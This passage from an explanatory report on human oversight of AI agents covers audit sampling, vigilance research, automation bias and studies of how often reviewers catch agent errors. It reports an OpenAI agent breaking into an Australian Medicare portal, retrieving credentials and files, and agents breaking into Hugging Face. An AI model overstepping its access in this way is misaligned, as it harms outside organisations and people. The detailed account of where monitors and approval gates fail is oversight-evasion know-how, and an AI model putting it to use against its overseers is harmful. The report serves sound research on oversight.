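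These figures assume that she recognises a wrong deletion whenever she checks one. If she recognises only half of them, 157 checks give her a 73% chance of finding at least one. Finding no errors in a small sample is also weak reassurance. Even if 50 of the 400 deletions were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single disastrous action. If one action out of *N* is wrong, a reviewer who checks *n* of them at random has an *n ÷ N* chance of finding it, so she would have to check 95% of the log for a 95% chance.

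**Risk-based selection** means checking the actions that seem most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if they are. It finds more errors than random sampling whenever errors are more common in the selected group than in the whole log. The last-opened column that exposed the six folders in the approval table would also expose them in the log, so the administrator would need to check six actions instead of 157.

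But she has to choose the right column. If she starts with the largest folders, she may never reach the six, because price lists and templates take up little space. If she starts with the most recently changed, she repeats the agent's own mistake and the six look safe. Either order would work worse than a random sample. Risk-based selection misses the kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, and it can't estimate the overall error rate, because the selected actions aren't typical. A sensible audit therefore checks the suspicious actions first and adds a random sample of the rest. If the random sample keeps turning up errors, the company needs to revise its criteria for what counts as suspicious.

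### Almost twelve weeks from access to notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI was running an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public ones. Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public după ce modele sale au spart* reports that the task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent tried a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password.

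Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of messages released to parliament:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI documented the access after reviewing "billions" of test and training runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
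| September 11 | Staff saw the email during a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirmed the weakness | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials were told | 92 |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to August 11, which fits this timeline.

OpenAI failed to detect the access for the first 54 days. It found the access during a review that it began after a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the access but didn't tell the government. A better search of the logs would have shortened only the first delay. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The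 Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by October the company said the model had retrieved both credentials and internal files, as Mediafax and Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* both report. Early notice of stolen credentials matters because they can remain usable until somebody replaces them. The government couldn't be sure of everything the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*. The people affected therefore depended on records held by the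 company whose agent had caused the problem.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor. The government closed the portal and moved its data to a more secure system, but it couldn't undo the access.

It has also had difficulty assigning responsibility. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report rogue models immediately, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety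 reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The same article adds that the government hasn't released the review's findings.

OpenAI now monitors models during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet unexpectedly. Kwon said this allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours, though Infobae doesn't specify when the 48 hours began. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) detected unusual data transfers during a test on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. By then, some of the agents had already engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations.

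### Eight tutors reading logs for three months

Even a timely audit requires people to keep reading the logs. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed an AI learning assistant as part of their jobs. The assistant discussed exercises with 159 students. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, identify bad behaviour by the assistant and write feedback on how it should have responded. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

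The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each was a separate conversation and no two tutors read the same one, reading the minimum of 40 a week for twelve weeks would cover about a fifth of them.

By the first workshop, in week six, tutors were calling the work "boring" and "tedious", and they mentioned it less in their meetings as the term went on. Most didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. It had no effect for the first two months because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students.

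In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations by features such as length, save them for later, share them with other tutors, receive comments on their feedback and message students. At the same time, they used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less and give away less in its hints.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, and several liked sharing conversations. All but one rated themselves more competent and better informed in the task than before, and that tutor's rating stayed the same. But the tutors still found the work repetitive and doubted that it mattered. They also rated it slightly less manageable, perhaps because the end of term was busier.

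The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, there was no comparison group, and the assistant changed at the same time, so the study can't show which change helped. Faas and colleagues measured the tutors' experience of the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The filter could make an audit more pleasant but less reliable if tutors use it to find interesting conversations, since the dull ones may contain errors too.

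The tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error. One noticed that he had criticised opposite things in two conversations. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. The storage company would have the same problem if one auditor counted a folder as "in use" when anyone had opened it that year and another only when someone had edited it.

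### When an audit is enough on its own

The main argument for relying on audits is scale. Nobody could have reviewed all the students' conversations live, and Faas and colleagues expect delayed review to become more common as agents do more. Audits were also a reasonable choice for the course because, although a poor hint can't be withdrawn once a student has read it, it usually does little harm and a tutor can correct it later.

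Audit alone is reasonable for an agent that changes things if people can reverse its actions or easily make up for them, if errors show up in the record, and if someone reviews them while they can still be repaired. The harm that can build up between reviews must also be tolerable. Suppose the storage job made six wrong deletions every night and the administrator read the log once a week. She would face 42 wrong deletions and could restore only the latest six. Keeping deleted folders for two weeks would let her restore all 42, if she found them.

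Audit alone is a poor choice for the emails, for payments the company can't recover, and for access to secrets. It is also a poor choice when the harm falls on outsiders, who can't read the log and may not know they need to protect themselves. The Australian government couldn't fix its portal until OpenAI told it about the weakness. An agent with open internet access therefore needs limits that the harness enforces before actions take effect, even if its owner plans to read the logs carefully.

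## Why attention fails when people monitor automation

A person who approves an agent's actions, watches it work or reads its log has to notice a few wrong actions among many right ones. Psychologists began studying this kind of work because of radar. Operators in the Second World War worked eight-hour shifts, and Norman Mackworth observed that they missed many targets after a fairly short time, as Noyes recounts.

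Mackworth built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, at the Royal Air Force's request. A pointer moved around a dial in equal steps, and the observer had to report an occasional double step. In his 1948 results, accuracy generally fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the **vigilance decrement**. For someone supervising an AI agent, it would be a fall in the **detection rate**, the share of actual errors or dangerous actions that she notices and blocks.

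*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that presented observers with about 30 signals an hour. People caught between 67% and 85% of the signals at the start and between about 50% and 75% by the end.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Someone who starts missing double steps may have become worse at telling them from single steps, or may now want more evidence before reporting a double step. The psychologist Donald Broadbent explained the difference at a symposium in 1961, using **signal detection theory**.

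Suppose the storage administrator could score how suspicious each folder on her list looks. Folders that are safe to delete score 0 on average, and folders still in use score 2. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1, so some safe folders look more suspicious than some that are in use. Her **sensitivity** is how well she can tell the two groups apart, measured as the distance between their averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. Her **criterion** is the score above which she objects to deleting a folder, which represents how much evidence she needs.

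If she wants to give as many right answers as possible, the best criterion depends on how common bad deletions are:

*criterion = sensitivity ÷ 2 + ln(safe folders ÷ folders in use) ÷ sensitivity*

| Folders in use, out of 400 | Best criterion | Folders in use that she misses | Safe folders she objects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 16%, or 32 folders | 16%, or 32 folders |
| 40 | 2.1 | 54%, or about 22 folders | 2%, or about 6 folders |
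| 6 | 3.1 | 86%, or about 5 folders | 0.1%, or less than 1 folder |

She is equally good at judging folders in all three rows. But when only 6 folders are in use, an objection is so likely to be mistaken that she makes the fewest errors by hardly ever objecting. If she kept her criterion at 1, she would miss only one of the 6 but object to about 62 safe folders.

The stricter criterion makes sense only if a lost folder and a needless objection are equally bad. If losing a folder were about 66 times as bad, the administrator should return to a criterion of 1. The table also shows that if the supplier cuts the agent's mistakes from 40 to 6, the company loses about 5 folders instead of 22, but the administrator catches only one bad deletion in seven.

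Baddeley and Colquhoun found the same pattern in a 1969 experiment. They showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The larger disk appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows. When larger disks were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

False alarms help researchers tell the two explanations apart. A stricter criterion raises misses and lowers false alarms, but if the administrator's sensitivity fell from 2 to 1 and her criterion stayed midway between the two groups, both error rates would rise from 16% to 31%.

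### Whether people tire, get bored or look away

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people's criterion or their sensitivity changes during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that the criterion became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that sensitivity fell. In 1977, John Swets, who had helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments and found that the criterion became stricter in almost all of them. He considered a loss of sensitivity unlikely in most tasks. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman argued that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

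By contrast, a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and the great majority showed some loss of sensitivity.

*The vigilance decrement* questions that evidence for two reasons. Many studies recorded too few false alarms to measure sensitivity reliably. Observers may also have looked away for part of the session, which would reduce both correct reports and false alarms. Suppose someone with a sensitivity of 2 catches 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless events. If she looks away for 30% of the session, those rates fall to 59% and 11%. A researcher who didn't know this would calculate a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while she was watching.

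Researchers also disagree about why attention fails. One explanation is that monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. In a simulated 40-minute drive in a partly automated car, people detected fewer hazards as time went on, did worse when researchers made the monitoring more demanding, and reported high workload and stress. The other explanation is that monitoring is too dull to hold attention, so people's minds wander. Mackworth found that a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on how well people were doing, could reduce or remove the decline in performance. Neither the call nor the feedback gives the observer much rest, so these results fit boredom better than exhaustion.

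Breaks help under either account. In 1958, McCormack found that longer breaks restored more of people's speed, which is consistent with recovering a depleted resource. The same year, Jenkins found that 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement, though 30 seconds seems short for recovering from exhaustion. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that no single theory would explain all the results, and that still seems right. Telling people to try harder didn't work for Mackworth, so an employer's instruction to stay alert is unlikely to help much.

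### Rare targets

People can also miss rare targets when they have unlimited time to look at each image. In an experiment from *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background, and they were surprisingly bad at finding it when few images contained one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets in experiments where a tenth of the images or fewer contain one.

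One kind of target can be rare even if targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs's study of data from an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who often stops an agent from overwriting files may still miss the one time it emails a password.

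The stricter criterion is part of the explanation. People also search for less time before deciding that there is nothing to find (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). An approval gate doesn't prevent either problem. It gives the administrator unlimited time, but after 50 harmless requests she may spend only a second on the next one.

People may also miss rare targets because they respond too quickly, and they know at once that they have made a mistake. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and far fewer misses remained. If that were the whole explanation, giving people a short time to withdraw an approval would solve much of the problem at an approval gate.

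Evidence from a hospital suggests that people also miss things because they are rare. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a member of the research team estimates that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. The researchers chose the cases, so the 30% doesn't measure the hospital's usual miss rate.

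### Failures of steadily reliable automation

Automation also gives people a reason to look elsewhere. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The computer's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the computer's failures than the others were, an effect researchers call **complacency**.

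*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a version with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The computer caught 14 at its high setting and 9 at its low setting, leaving 2 or 7 for the person. People whose computer alternated between the two settings soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions left to them, while people whose computer stayed at one setting remained well below that. When the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but still didn't catch up with the first.

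People did about equally badly with a computer whose reliability stayed constant, whether it caught 14 malfunctions or 9. Those with the less reliable computer had 7 failures to find in each block, more than the alternating group had on average, so rarity alone can't explain their poor performance. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed view of a machine that always behaves the same way. But each of the two constant-reliability groups had only six people, too few to rule out a real difference between them.

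The researchers had told participants to supervise the computer but to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the monitoring, so their inattention wasn't simply laziness. In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently. A storage administrator who answers customers' questions while the agent runs is in a worse position to catch failures than one who only watches the agent.

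### Following the computer against the evidence

People can also make the wrong decision when they have correct information in front of them. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes despite evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment she published with two colleagues in 1999. They had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, watch its gauges and press a button at certain points on a map. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

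The aid failed to mention 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these 6 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka calls these misses *omission errors*. On another 6 occasions, the aid told students to do something that the instruments showed was wrong. Following such an instruction is a *commission error*, and students made an average of 3.92 of them (65%). Only one student made none, and 23% made all six.

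A supervisor who checks on an agent only after an alarm risks an omission error. An approver risks a commission error if she accepts the agent's claim that a folder is unused even though the storage system shows someone opened it yesterday.

The aid was 94% reliable both in mentioning events and in giving correct instructions, but students guessed about 82% for each, so simple overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the results. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A company that measured only overall accuracy would therefore see an improvement and might not notice the new kinds of error.

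The effect also appeared in a second experiment, in which 144 students working alone or in pairs made an average of 3.25 out of 6 possible commission errors. Professionals make such errors too. Aviation Today (2000) describes pilots on simulated flights who saw a false engine fire message. Researchers had reminded them that they could check five other indicators. Almost all of them shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough evidence of a fire.

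### Taking over after watching

A person who notices a failure still has to work out what to do. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, and then made the system fail. People who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people receiving information passively instead of working through it themselves. The results depended heavily on how much control people had kept over the decisions.

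An administrator who hasn't followed an agent's work needs more time to stop it safely. She first has to find out which folders it has deleted, why it chose them and whether the remaining emails should still go out. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes that switching from monitoring to controlling also takes time.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why the problem gets worse over time. A designer may automate a job because people are unreliable, but the designer makes mistakes too, and someone still has to do whatever the machine can't. Bainbridge says this can leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for them (quoted in Inner Airmanship, 2018).

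The operator also loses the practice those tasks need. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved an industrial process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones sent it back and forth past the target. Someone who only watches the machine loses this skill, but has to take over when something has gone wrong and the process is hardest to control. Diagnosing a fault also takes mental skill. The storage administrator may know which odd-looking folders matter because she used to clean up the storage herself, but she may lose that knowledge after a few years of watching an agent do it.

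### The Tempe crash

Uber's test-car operator in Tempe had only the rare, difficult part of the driving left to do. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes when it hit the pedestrian, according to the NTSB. So a long shift alone doesn't explain her failure.

The operator's use of her phone fits one explanation for missed signals, that the observer isn't looking. It also resembles what happened in the flight-simulator experiments, where people neglected the automated task when they had something else to do. But those participants were assigned their other tasks, whereas the operator chose to use her phone, against company rules.

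The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention, but also Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate ways to address their "automation complacency". Uber's policy was to check logs and dashboard video at random, but it couldn't give investigators any records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

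Visual Expert, a website about human perception, finds the verdict surprising because, it argues, the board accepted evidence that even short periods of watching an automated car reduce vigilance, then named the person watching as the probable cause. This is a good objection to any design that assumes a person's attention won't lapse, but a weaker defence of the operator, because the experiments mostly show how attention fails in people who are trying to watch. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, addressed the wider problem by telling other companies testing such cars on public roads that "this crash, it was about you" (The Verge, 2019).

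### How far the laboratory results carry over

In the Clock Test, a double step is over in an instant, but a request at an approval gate stays on the screen until somebody answers it. In 1971, Broadbent concluded that detections don't fall over time when signals stay visible. The classic vigilance decrement therefore applies more directly to an administrator watching deletions scroll past than to one answering requests. An administrator answering requests may still approve a bad deletion, because the rare-target effect and automation bias don't depend on signals disappearing quickly.

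Most of these experiments also used students or other volunteers, for whom a missed signal had no serious consequences. An administrator who could lose her own team's files has more reason to look carefully, and she can ask a colleague about a folder. But laboratory signals are often far more common than real errors. A vigilance experiment might include 30 signals an hour, while an administrator might see one bad request in a week.

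Experience doesn't reliably protect people from missing automation's mistakes. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate in reading mammograms, but the less experienced were more likely to follow it. Among pilots, however, Mosier and colleagues found that the more experienced made more omission errors. A company therefore can't assume that its most senior administrator will be the best at catching an agent's mistakes, and would have to test her with known errors to find out.

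## Measuring how many agent errors people catch

Measuring the share of errors a reviewer catches requires knowing how many errors there were. That number is unknown in ordinary work, because a missed error looks like any other approved action in the log. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many of them people catch. In tests with AI agents, people have caught between 8% and about 80% of the planted errors, depending on the error.

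### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic published the largest of these tests in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

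The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which now replaces most prompts in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With so many testers, the human figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points either way.

The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. This means that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check stopped alone. If people and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people.

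Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Research on rare targets would predict a fall, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late or how the experimenters chose when to show it. If hasty testers got through more prompts before the command appeared, part of the fall may be due to their haste rather than to fatigue.

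Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The artificial setting could have pushed the rate in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer with a week's unsaved work on the machine might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated might also read more carefully than usual.

Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers or the check refused. The participants are "professional testers" in the article but "paid developers" in a chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes. The difference matters because someone who rarely writes code may not know what a command does.

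Willison, who writes about AI coding tools, accepts that people stop reading repeated confirmation prompts, but points out that the automated check would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. No independent researchers appear to have repeated the experiment on human reviewers.

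The closest independent comparison is Yan's experiment with an imaginary assistant, in which people who had to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. The rate varied greatly by action. Of the 34 people in that group, 4 (12%) stopped the assistant from calling the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 (79%) stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they often had reason to say no. The unrequested actions were also milder. A call to the airport might be unnecessary, but few people would consider it dangerous.

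### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

A reviewer of finished work has a different problem, because work that contains errors may still run and pass the available tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses.

Each participant received two correct programs, two with a *silent defect* that passed the automatic checks, and two with a *blatant defect* that failed them, with a comment explaining what was wrong. Participants couldn't submit a program until it passed, so they didn't need to be vigilant to notice the blatant defects. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

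Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In one task, the agent's program ignored refunds when adding up gym members' charges, and 75% of participants fixed it. In another, the program merged two classes into one if the second began exactly when the first ended, and only 8% fixed it.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things people might mean by good oversight. **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

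In the experiment, participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 to 34 of the 43 programs they handed in with an unresolved silent defect. They made at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

A check was useful only if it targeted the right risk. For example, a participant could expose the billing error by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the total came to zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in 5 of them they didn't realise what it meant. In another 4, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Counting those 4 as catches, because an approver would only have to refuse the program, would raise the rate from 39% to 45%.

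Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements were less informative. People who fixed a defect appeared to move their eyes less, but most of that pattern disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Companies therefore have little basis for using eye movements to tell whether reviewers are paying attention.

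Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two sets, they saw the results of their first three programs, and one said that a failure made them suspect "a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful in an experiment full of planted defects, but it might fade in a job where most of the agent's work is sound. There is weak evidence of this in the data. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between, and the second figure comes from only six people.

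### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An agent can also make errors when a website uses **dark patterns**, which are designs that mislead users, such as pre-ticked boxes and sign-up forms that look compulsory. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites with 16 dark patterns for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Each of 22 people did eight of 16 tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, on the other eight.

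The supervisors watched a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task. They couldn't correct a step and then let the agent carry on, as they might with a live agent.

For 10 of the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often for 4 designs and less often for 2. When a box was ticked in advance, for example, 80% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people working alone. When a sign-up form only looked compulsory, the figures were 25% and 40%. Each percentage comes from about a dozen people, so small differences mean little.

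Supervisors can avoid a manipulation without detecting it. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Supervisors' avoidance rates for the 11 ranged from 91% to 100%, but if Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, supervisors could have avoided those manipulations by letting the video play. Their rates for the other 5 ranged from 25% to 82%, which better indicates what supervision added.

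Supervisors also reported noticing fewer manipulations than people working alone. Several looked only at the product Operator selected and missed misleading claims about the others. Some avoided a manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, but in a real job this would also leave the work undone.

Operator dates from early 2025, and Tang and colleagues warn that later versions may have different weaknesses. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how often dark patterns work on current agents. The narrowing of supervisors' attention is less specific to Operator, because newer agents still show people only the page they chose, not the pages they passed over.

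### Do experienced reviewers stop looking?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how people review agents' work over several months, which hour-long experiments can't show. It used records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to study reviews of **pull requests**, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before they become part of a project. It covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents, and who wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025.

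The reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The rates are low because a reviewer can also request changes or just comment. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers approved more often over time, while 28% approved less often.

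Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people approve by reflex after many good experiences. Comments per review fell by 22%, and fell most among people whose approval rates rose most. Over the same months, approval of pull requests written by humans in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. There was also no decrease in the size of the agents' pull requests that might have made them easier to approve.

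These findings also fit justified trust. Reviewers who find fewer problems in the code have less to comment on, and an approval usually needs less explanation than a request for changes. If the code improved, approvals would therefore rise and comments fall even if everyone read as carefully as before. If only the agents' code improved, approvals would rise only for the agents. The agents did receive updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality.

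Approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it tracked the date, which is their best evidence that better agents aren't the whole explanation. If they were, the date should matter more. But each person's experience grows as the months pass, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experience may also teach reviewers what a particular agent does well, and approving that work faster would be sensible.

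Review times don't settle the question either. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in a queue, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined 10,104 of the reviewers' comments from the same data. They measured the variety of words, the amount of information per word, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked for a change. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but none of the four measures declined.

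That weakens the claim that reviewers approve reflexively but doesn't refute it, because a review with no comments doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code. The records show that experienced reviewers approve more. To find out whether they also miss more defects, someone would have to plant defects or trace later failures back to the pull requests that caused them.

### Why the rates have no useful average

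Researchers can occasionally count the errors that agents make on their own, without planting any. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. Other agents also caught errors, and may have caught some before the person could. Such counts also leave out any errors that nobody noticed.

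The studies so far compare as follows:

| Study | Task | Type of error | Participants | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approve an agent's commands | One clearly dangerous command | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% blocked |
| Yan | Approve every action of a simulated assistant | Actions the user hadn't requested | 34 people from outside the software industry | 60% blocked (12% to 79% by action) |
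| Dissanayake and colleagues | Check an agent's finished code | Silent defects | 36 people who knew Python | 39% fixed (8% to 75% by task) |
| Tang and colleagues | Watch a recorded web agent | Manipulative designs | 22 adults | 25% to 100% avoided, by design |
| *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* | Work with agents on X-ray experiments | Errors the agents made themselves | The human member of the team | 12%, 12% and 26% detected |
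| Yu and colleagues | Review agents' code on GitHub | Unknown | 400 repeat reviewers | Not measured |

The last column mixes several quantities, so an average across them would not be meaningful. A tester had to refuse a command, a programmer had to repair a defect, and a supervisor could avoid a trap without seeing it.

The average would also depend on how the experiments were weighted. Pooling all the cases from Anthropic's experiment and the silent-defect experiment gives 15%, because Anthropic had so many testers. Weighting the two experiments equally gives 26.5%, and neither figure describes an actual group of reviewers.

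Even within one study, the catch rate depends on which errors the researchers chose. If they had replaced the billing error with a second one as hard to spot as the merged classes, the rate would have been about 28% instead of 39%, with the same people and agent. The rates do support the more modest conclusion that a company shouldn't assume its reviewers catch most errors just because they can stop them.

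### What such rates would mean for the storage company

Suppose the administrator reviews each of the 400 proposed deletions, 6 of which are wrong, and has the same detection rate as Anthropic's testers. The average number she catches is the number of errors multiplied by the rate:

*6 × 0.136 ≈ 0.8*

She would catch fewer than one of the six on average. If her chance of missing each folder doesn't depend on whether she missed the others, the chance that she catches none is:

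*(1 − 0.136)⁶ ≈ 0.42*

The same sums with other rates give very different results:

| Detection rate | Wrong deletions caught, on average | Chance of catching none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.3 | 74% |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 0.8 | 42% |
| 39% (silent defects in code) | 2.3 | 5% |
| 60% (unrequested actions by a simulated assistant) | 3.6 | 0.4% |

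With 400 separate requests, the first row may be closer to her situation than the second, because 350 of them would come after the first 50.

The average is correct whether or not her mistakes are independent, but the 42% chance of catching none assumes they are. All six folders are on the list because of the same faulty rule, so she may spot it and save every folder, or miss it and save none. If she always caught all six or none, she would still catch 0.8 on average, but the chance of catching none would rise to 86%.

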